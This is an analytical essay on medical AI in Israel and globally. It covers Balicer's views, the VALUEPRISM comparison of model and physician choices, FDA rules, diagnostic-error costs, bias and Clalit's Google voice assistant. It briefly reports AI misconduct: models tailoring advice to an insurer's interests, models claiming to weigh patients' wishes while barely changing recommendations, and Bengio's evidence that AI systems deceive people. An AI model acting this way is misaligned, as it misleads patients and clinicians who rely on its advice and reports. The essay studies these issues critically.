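The label has practical problems. Evaluators would have to keep replacing the test cases, because developers may train new models on them. According to Basu, the paper concluded that no existing organisation combines the AI, medical and ethical expertise to run the scheme. If one sentence in a prompt can change the advice, as in the insurer example, the label would also have to cover the instructions that the hospital or insurer has added, and somebody would have to repeat the tests when those change.

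It would also need reference data on what people in different places prefer. In *The Human Values Project*, Kohane (2025) calls for an international effort to collect such data, starting with triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* mentions rural India and cities in China and the United States as possible test sites.

### What VALUEPRISM measured

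VALUEPRISM, the instrument that Chandak and colleagues built, is a first step towards such measurements. It consists of 50 written cases, each with two medically reasonable options. In one, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against the patient's will. Holding the patient serves beneficence (acting in the patient's interest) and nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), but violates autonomy and justice. A language model drafted the cases, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 they reviewed. The researchers put the remaining cases to 25 physicians in the United States and to the 12 models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

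The researchers compared them using entropy, which in this study measures how divided a set of answers is. If a share *p* of the answers favours one option, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). It is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. The physicians' median was 0.855, equivalent to 18 of the 25 choosing one option and seven choosing the other. Eleven of the 12 models had a median of zero, so each gave the same answer all ten times on at least half of the cases.

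The two figures are not directly comparable, because one comes from a single model answering repeatedly and the other from 25 people answering once each. A single physician asked ten times might be just as consistent, but the study did not test this, so it doesn't show that a model is more rigid than a doctor.

It does support the worry about scale. Suppose 100 patients face the same dilemma, on which doctors split 18 to 7. If each saw a different doctor, about 28 would hear the minority view, and any of the 100 could ask for a second opinion. If they all consulted the same model, probably none would hear the minority view. The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided physicians most, so a patient couldn't tell from how firmly a model answers that doctors disagree.

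The researchers also estimated each model's priorities from its choices. They marked whether each option promoted or violated each of the four values, found the weights that best explained the choices, and converted the weights into shares. Eight of the 12 models were no further from the physicians' pooled profile than 95% of individual physicians were. Autonomy's share was 6% to 13% for the other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro), compared with 44% for the physicians.

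"Within the physicians' range" is a fairly lenient standard, because the physicians differed a lot from one another. The shares are also uncertain. When other physicians redid the markings, only six models kept the same top value, although the ranking of models by distance from the physicians stayed largely the same. The panel was small, unpaid and mostly from academic hospitals, so it can't represent Israeli doctors, let alone patients. OpenAI paid for part of the research, but its own model was one of the four outliers, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the results.

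None of this tests the insurer example, because the researchers told every model to answer as an experienced physician advising a patient, never as an insurer or a hospital that earns money from scans. The faults also differ, since VALUEPRISM found models whose choices stayed consistent, while Balicer's example describes a model that changes its advice to suit whoever is asking. A model could have both faults, because its advice may stay the same when the wording changes but shift when the role does. A direct test would change only the role in the prompt, keeping the patient the same, across many cases and models.

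Basu's pilot came closer by varying the patient's stated wishes. Four models received two cases with different wishes, such as valuing quality of life over length of life. Every response included a statement that these wishes had been taken into account, but the recommendations shifted by an average of only about half a point to one point on a five-point scale of treatment aggressiveness. The pilot used only two cases, the aggressiveness ratings came from the models themselves, and a small change is sometimes right. Still, the result suggests that a doctor can't rely on a model's statement that it has considered the patient's wishes.

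### From "whisperer" to "frontline caregiver"

Both concerns become more serious if no doctor reads the advice before the patient does. In his opinion piece after the December 2025 summit, Balicer described three stages. AI began as a "whisperer" that advises clinicians. It has become a "navigator" that helps rank cases and direct patients to the right kind of care. C-Pi's list of patients to call in fits this description. He wrote that AI agents will soon act as a "frontline caregiver" in simple, low-risk situations, and he compared such a system to a colleague or trainee who needs supervision and clear limits.

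Balicer was blunter on the panel that ynet published on 3 December 2026. He opened by saying that over 40% of US doctors use AI, that almost half of doctors use it to decide which drugs to give, and that no authority supervises the product at all.

He did not name the product in ynet's account, but the figure matches OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians that answers from medical literature. Sermo, a network for doctors, says over 40% of US physicians reported using OpenEvidence daily by mid-2025. Paragi (2026), in *OpenEvidence Assessment*, attributes the same figure to the company. According to beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*, OpenEvidence told NBC News that about 65% of US doctors had used it in April 2026, across almost 27 million clinical encounters.

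Balicer's figure is therefore probably out of date and too low as a measure of overall use. It also comes from a company with an interest in appearing widely used. His claim about drugs goes further than the figure supports. By the company's numbers, the average user consulted it about 42 times that month, or roughly twice per working day, and some of those questions must have been about diagnosis, dosage or a half-remembered guideline.

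"No authority" is roughly right in effect, but in the United States this is partly deliberate policy. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that software advising health professionals can fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) medical device rules if it lets them independently review the basis for its advice. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed enforcement further for software that gives a single recommendation. This covers some generative AI, provided clinicians can verify the logic and data behind its recommendations, according to Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026).

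The exemption depends on the human check that Balicer expects to disappear. It covers only advice to professionals, so a system that advises patients directly would not qualify.

The FDA has not settled on an approach to generative AI in medical devices. In August it published a discussion paper and asked for comments (FDA, 2026). The paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). Balicer's stages follow the first scale, and his "low-risk" condition the second. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, and Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, was still comparing proposals in early November.

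### Does the doctor stay in charge?

David Zeltzer (ynet prints the panellists' names in Hebrew, so English spellings vary), who heads research and development at Ichilov, replied to Balicer that usage at his hospital was probably as high or higher. He said nobody can block these tools, so the only answer is to teach people to use them, and Ichilov runs courses for doctors and nurses. He stressed that the treating clinician always makes the decision and that AI is only an advisory tool for now.

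Training is sensible, but it leaves a lot to the individual doctor. Even a doctor who has been taught to check sources can't see from a single answer that a model gives autonomy too little weight, because that only shows up across many cases. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that US provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their tools.

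A doctor's check on AI can also weaken while the doctor is still nominally in charge. Shahar Shelly, who developed an AI system at Rambam hospital in Haifa, warned in October that doctors may gradually lose the ability to reason unaided, ynet reported. Shelly suggests designing such systems so that the doctor must complete one step of each decision alone.

Balicer did not accept Zeltzer's reassurance. He said AI would not remain an adviser for long, and that within two to three years autonomous systems would talk to patients and give them recommendations.

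This is hard to reconcile with some of his other statements. In early 2026 he said that the doctor decides on the treatment, which is true of C-Pi today. In the Ben-Gurion profile he says that human oversight will "largely" remain essential and that AI will strengthen doctors for the foreseeable future, though some systems may carry out defined tasks directly with patients. These statements are consistent if the autonomous systems handle only simple, low-risk cases, as his opinion piece says. For example, a system could renew a hay fever prescription while a doctor decides on chemotherapy.

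But ynet's account of his forecast includes no such limit, and somebody has to judge that a case is low-risk before any doctor has seen it. Most headaches are harmless, but it is difficult to recognise the few that are not. If the AI does this sorting, it is already making an important decision. Balicer will also face this question in practice, because Clalit is building a health assistant with Google.

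### Will AI make care more humane?

Balicer told CTech that the biggest threat to humane medicine is bureaucracy and the burden on doctors. He said AI will take over the exhausting technical work, free doctors to look patients in the eye, and so "save the humanity in medicine". This is plausible for paperwork, and researchers have begun to test it. *Is AI in Hospitals Really Helping Patients?* (2026) lists a randomised trial of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes.

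Saving time on notes doesn't guarantee longer conversations. A health system that is short of money may use the saved minutes to see more patients. Bashe recalls that electronic health records also came with great promises, then added administrative work where nobody had designed the workflow carefully. C-Pi also takes up doctors' time by finding patients for them to call in, although that work may be well worth doing.

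The promise also conflicts with Balicer's own forecast. A patient gets more of the doctor's attention when AI writes the notes but none when AI conducts the consultation, although other patients may then get more.

Dina Ben Yehuda, who heads haematology at Hadassah hospital in Jerusalem, argued for human contact on the December panel. She said that compassion is not a hug but a drug that sets off physiological mechanisms, and that a computer will never manage the silences and the touch. If she is right, a visit without a doctor leaves out part of the treatment even when the advice is correct. Her argument still leaves room for AI in some visits, since renewing a prescription may need little compassion and some patients would rather skip the trip. But patients don't always start with their real worry, and someone who comes in about poor sleep may mention a recent death only because the doctor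 paused.

Clalit could check Balicer's prediction without waiting for autonomous systems. When it introduces a tool that is supposed to save time, it could record how long appointments last before and after, and ask patients whether the doctor listened to them.

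## The risk of not using AI, fair access and global rules

Balicer argues that when health systems put off using AI because of doubts about it, the delay harms patients too. After the December 2025 summit, he called this "Status Quo Risk", the harm that continues when nobody introduces better tools. He wrote that the dangers of not adopting AI came up repeatedly in the UN advisory body's discussions.

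Balicer argues that present care does great harm, that this harm rarely enters public debate because hardly anyone measures it, and that AI can reduce it. He also argues that people forgive machines' errors less readily than human ones, which makes them too willing to delay using AI. If all this is true, someone who wants to postpone a tool owes patients an explanation, just like someone who wants to introduce one.

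The principle is sound. A hospital that leaves a proven alert switched off for a year has made a choice about its patients, even if nobody recorded a decision. But the principle shows only that using AI and not using it both need reasons. Which is better depends on the premises.

### How much harm present care does

Balicer's figures come from *The Economics of Diagnostic Safety* (Slawomirski, Kelly and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. He writes that "roughly 15 percent" of diagnoses in developed countries are incorrect, delayed or inaccurate. The paper gives the share as "up to 15%", depending on the setting, so Balicer presents the top of a range as an average.

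He also cites their estimate that diagnostic errors consume 17.5% of health spending. It has three parts:

| Type of error | Share of health spending | How the paper reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis (wrong, late or missed) | 11% | Same figure as for all harm during treatment |
| Overdiagnosis | 5.5% | 2.5% for unnecessary tests, 3% for the treatment that follows |
| Underdiagnosis of neglected groups and diseases | 1% | A "conservative" estimate from how common it is |

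The 11% figure for misdiagnosis is weakly supported. Slawomirski and colleagues add up the cost of harm during treatment in hospitals (5.4%), primary care (1.7%, excluding misdiagnosis to avoid counting it twice) and long-term care (3.9%), which comes to 11%. They then conclude that misdiagnosis "therefore" also costs about 11%, without a calculation to connect the two. They may have relied on research they quote just before, which suggests that misdiagnosis may kill more people than all other safety failures combined, but a comparison of deaths doesn't show that the costs are equal.

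The paper also cites an estimate that misdiagnosis, including malpractice cases, costs the US $100 billion a year, or about 2% of its health spending. Using 2% instead of 11% would lower the total from 17.5% to under 9%.

So Balicer has little basis for calling the figures "likely conservative". His first premise still holds, because even 9% is an enormous sum. Slawomirski and colleagues also cite an estimate of 371,000 deaths a year from misdiagnosis in the United States, though they warn that the estimate depends on how researchers define and detect errors.

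Balicer's description of the costs as "human errors" is more misleading, because overdiagnosis often happens without anyone misreading a test. In South Korea, thyroid cancer diagnoses rose sharply between 1999 and 2008 after the national scheme began paying a fee for testing. Over 90% of the cancers were small, and the death rate hardly changed. Overdiagnosis and overtreatment account for nearly a third of the OECD estimate, and a system that searches every patient's record every night could make that part worse. The paper mentions this danger as "digital overdiagnosis".

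The second premise is well supported. Most countries that answered the OECD's survey do not routinely collect data on how well their doctors diagnose. Balicer told ICT&Health in 2024 that no one knows how many errors a health system makes each day. His point is fair, but it is another reason not to be confident that the published estimates are too low.

### Whether AI reduces the harm

The size of a harm is not evidence that a particular AI tool reduces it. The hepatitis C and ECG studies support using AI for two specific tasks, but other tools have done badly. Slawomirski and colleagues describe a sepsis alert, built into a major American records system, that missed almost 70% of the patients clinical teams identified.

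They also cite a 2024 study in which a language model working alone diagnosed written cases better than doctors did, while doctors who could consult the model did no better than doctors without it. Today's models are much stronger, but that doesn't help a patient whose doctor ignores the model's correct answers. The evidence on breast cancer screening is more encouraging, with signs that AI improves accuracy and reduces doctors' work.

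At Tel Aviv University in December 2025, Balicer showed a doctor's post titled "A Life Saved—Thanks to AI". As JNS reported, an alert had prompted the doctor to order a test, which revealed dangerously high blood pressure that routine visits had missed. The doctor wrote that he would not have ordered the test on his own. The case is a good example of what these systems can do, but it can't show how many other patients had the same test without benefit.

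Hospitals can also improve on the status quo without AI. Test results that arrive after a patient has left hospital often get no follow-up, and in some studies, assigning nurses or clerks to the job raised the follow-up rate from below 10% to almost 60%. A hospital with money for one project might help more patients this way than with a predictive model. A fair assessment would compare AI with the best other use of the same money.

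Balicer told CTech in New York that AI becomes a tool for prevention "rather than exploitation of the system" when incentives favour the patient, which he thinks capitation ensures. By that reasoning, a hospital paid for each procedure could use AI to add to the harm he wants to reduce.

### When a delay is worth its cost

Suppose a new tool has a 60% chance of preventing ten deaths a month and a 40% chance of causing five, and nobody would notice the harm without a trial. Using it everywhere at once would save four lives a month on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5). A six-month trial would give up 24 of those lives, or fewer if half the patients get the tool during the trial. But afterwards the hospital would keep the tool only if it worked, which raises the average to six lives a month (0.6 × 10). The two extra lives a month would make up for the delay within a year of the trial's end.

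With these numbers, a trial makes sense for a tool that will stay in use for years, but not for a stopgap in an epidemic. It made sense for Clalit to phone high-risk members in March 2020 without waiting for a trial, since advice to stay at home for a few weeks was unlikely to do much harm.

Balicer has also seen the harm haste can do. In the 2024 interview, he said that poorly designed IT systems had often made doctors' and nurses' daily work worse.

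Half the countries in the World Health Organization's European region have already introduced AI chatbots for patients, but only 8% have an AI strategy for health, according to a speech by WHO regional director Hans Kluge that UNRIC published. Kluge argued that the harm to people grows the longer governance lags behind deployment. He and Balicer could both be right, because one hospital can be slow to adopt a proven tool while another rushes into an untested one.

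### Forgiving people and forgiving machines

Balicer says studies "consistently" find people less forgiving of machines, though he names none in the piece. He compares medicine with self-driving cars, which face resistance in many countries despite evidence that they may be safer than human drivers.

Some of this caution is reasonable. If two doctors who judge independently each miss a disease in 10% of the patients who have it, both will miss it in only 1% of those patients. A model that misses it in 8% does better than either doctor alone, but getting a second opinion from the same model leaves the chance of a miss at 8%.

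Real doctors are not independent, because they learn from the same textbooks and share the same prejudices, so the difference is smaller in practice. Balicer could also have mentioned that once developers find a fault in a machine, one update can correct it everywhere, while retraining thousands of doctors takes years.

A stricter standard therefore makes sense for a tool that will advise millions of people, because its errors could affect many of them, as could errors in a national guideline written by humans. If a tool serves one small clinic and a doctor checks every output, it is harder to justify demanding far fewer errors from it than from the doctor.

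### What the public has agreed to

Officials sometimes blame public opinion for slow digitalisation. *Trust in the use of health data* (Weisband, Schachinger et al., 2024), which Balicer co-authored, found that Germans and Israelis largely agreed about sharing health data. The study used a mid-2023 survey of 1,219 Germans and 833 Israelis. Balicer told ICT&Health that many of his colleagues had thought Germans were unwilling to share their data and Israelis were relaxed about it.

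| Position | Germany | Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Favours an anonymised research database | 82.4% | 81.4% |
| Supports the use of their data in care by a doctor, clinic or health fund | 83.8% | 79.8% |
| Would actively donate their own data to research | 53.5% | 58.5% |
| Would share data with their own health fund | 49.1% | 65.3% |
| Supports use by drug companies | 30.7% | 28.3% |
| Supports use by big technology companies | 4.4% | 18.1% |

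These results support Balicer's main point, that public attitudes can't explain why Germany's digital health system is so far behind Israel's. He also said that support was "even higher" for using data to inform doctors, but that is true only of the Germans.

The figures above 80% also apply to a favourable case. The database question specified that the data would be anonymous and that researchers would comply with data protection rules. Support was lower, at just over half, for people donating their own data.

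None of these questions was about trusting medical advice from AI. Someone may give anonymous records to cancer researchers, which mainly risks their privacy, and still refuse to let a chatbot choose a dose, because a mistake could harm their health. More than a third of the public now turns to AI tools with medical questions, according to ynet, but that doesn't prove they trust the answers, since some may check them with a doctor.

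The low support for companies matters for Balicer's own plans, because in New York he invited start-ups to work with Clalit's data. The survey didn't cover start-ups, but its results are a reason for Clalit to ask its members whether they approve rather than assume it.

### Bias and fair access

Balicer's main example of bias is heart disease, which doctors misdiagnose more often in women than in men. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have the disease, and doctors diagnose 80 of the men and 60 of the women. A model that learns from the recorded diagnoses will underestimate the risk in women. If its developers test it against the same records, it will score well because the test counts the doctors' mistakes as correct.

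A bigger database would have the same gap, so the developers need evidence that doesn't depend on the first doctor's opinion, such as records of later heart attacks or a new review by specialists. Balicer writes that Clalit's models address bias "explicitly rather than retrospectively", but he doesn't give their accuracy for women and men separately.

Bias also complicates the status quo argument, because a model that learns from present care can preserve the faults in that care. Kohane made this point alongside Balicer at the 2026 HIMSS conference. In his account of the session, *AI Will Not Fix Health Care*, the moderator, Bashe, quotes Kohane's fear that "the worst parts of medicine get concrete poured over it".

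Fairness between countries raises different problems. In 2024 Balicer called for "broader, more equitable availability of talent, computation, and data", but a poor health system may lack even electronic records. C-Pi's kidney alert needs a laboratory result and a prescription in the same electronic record, so it cannot work in a clinic that keeps paper files. Such a clinic also lacks the electronic records needed to train a model like the hepatitis C one.

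Such a clinic could borrow a simple drug-safety rule or some of OPTICA's questions. It could also use another country's model after testing it on local patients, if it has somebody who can run the test. But it would still need enough staff and medicine to act on the results, because a better list of hepatitis C carriers does little for people who can't get the drugs. Balicer said at HIMSS that "the toughest choice is what not to do", and that choice is harder where there are fewer doctors.

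In some ways the status quo argument is strongest in poor countries. Slawomirski and colleagues name lack of access to care as the main cause of underdiagnosis, and where the alternative is no doctor, even a mediocre tool may do some good. But these countries also have fewer specialists who would notice if the tool failed. Overdiagnosis is a problem there too. By one estimate, the direct cost of malaria overdiagnosis in Sudan alone is $86 million.

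### Clalit's voice assistant

Clalit's project with Google is meant to widen access within Israel. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, is giving Clalit $2 million over two years for the project, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Google.org awards Clalit $2 million to develop AI system for patient access*. The grant comes to about 40 cents per member.

Patients will be able to speak to the assistant in their own language or dialect, including from a landline. It is meant to book appointments, ask about symptoms before a visit and give guidance afterwards. According to Israel National News, Clalit says few patients book online because its current platforms rely on formal written language, which can exclude people who mainly use a spoken dialect. The assistant should also help people whose phones block web applications and text messages.

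This is a sensible use of language models because the obstacle is language. But the assistant is still only a plan, and Clalit intends to run a pilot before a national launch. Clalit should report the pilot's results separately for each language group, because a high overall figure could hide failures among the dialect speakers the system was built for. If 90% of callers speak Hebrew and the system understands 98% of them, but only 70% of the dialect speakers who make up the rest, the overall figure is still about 95%.

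The symptom questions need the most careful testing. A mistake in a booking may waste a morning, but if the system records "pressure in my chest" as "tired", a patient having a heart attack could wait days for an appointment. Clalit could start with bookings and add triage only after nurses have compared the system's assessments with their own.

Clalit says it will remove personal details from the conversations and anonymise them. It can't do this at every stage, because booking an appointment requires knowing who the patient is, so Clalit should explain which details Google's systems receive.

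Clalit also plans to publish parts of the design for other public health systems to copy. They would still need a language model suited to their patients, and money to run it, because Clalit's version uses Google's Gemini model and cloud service.

### What the UN advisory body did

The UN AI Advisory Body could recommend ways to govern AI internationally but could not make rules. Its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), identified a "global governance deficit" and warned that the benefits of AI were going to a handful of states, companies and individuals. The report named data, computing and talent as the drivers of AI development, and Balicer called for fairer access to the same three resources.

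The members suggested pooling these resources in an international network modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. They also suggested collections of AI models that countries could adapt, much as generic medicines widen access to drugs. The final report followed in September 2024 and asked the UN to start work on a "globally inclusive" system of governance, according to GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI*. (The outlet's founder, Ian Bremmer, was one of the body's rapporteurs.)

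Neither report is a reliable guide to Balicer's own opinions. The final version of the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* is, by its own description, a "majority consensus" that no member has to endorse in full, and the members served in a personal capacity. Balicer called for fairer access in an interview, so that demand is clearly his own as well. The interview does not justify crediting him with the CERN idea.

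The advisory body's work helped lead to a permanent scientific panel of 40 experts. At the panel's first meeting in March 2026, the Secretary-General told the experts they did not "start from zero", as Global Issues' *‘The world is looking to you for clarity’* reported. Balicer is not a member, and the only Israeli on the panel is Lior Rokach, a computer scientist at Ben-Gurion University.

The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel provides evidence for discussion at the Dialogue, but neither can order a company or hospital to do anything. For now, national law and checks such as OPTICA will affect Clalit's patients much more directly.

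### Misinformation or loss of control

In February 2024, ICT&Health asked Balicer which AI issues came up most at a high political level. He said he worried more about misinformation and the erosion of trust in democratic societies than about a takeover by artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). He still wanted guardrails for longer-term risks.

Balicer does not return to this ranking in his 2026 interviews and opinion pieces. The closest he comes is his warning in New York that if we don't control the hidden values in AI models, "they will control our fate". He was warning about biased medical advice, not predicting that AI will escape human control. Nor did he predict that in his December forecast of autonomous systems, which was about AI that talks to patients.

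The scientific panel's co-chairs emphasise different dangers. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel laureate, is closer to Balicer. She calls information integrity "the core of the battle" in UN News' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, points to growing evidence that AI systems deceive people. He says science can't guarantee that more capable systems won't cause catastrophic harm, either on their own or when malicious people use them.

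The lack of a guarantee doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is. But Balicer gave no probabilities either, and he was speaking when AI was far less capable. Someone could also think misinformation is the more likely harm and still put more effort into preventing loss of control, because loss of control might be impossible to reverse.

Balicer's argument about the status quo makes his ranking harder to defend. He says people neglect the harm of existing care because nobody measures it. Loss of control is also hard to measure, so the lack of a figure is no reason to treat it as a minor risk. But misdiagnosis already harms patients every day, and a doctor deciding what to work on this year can reasonably start there.
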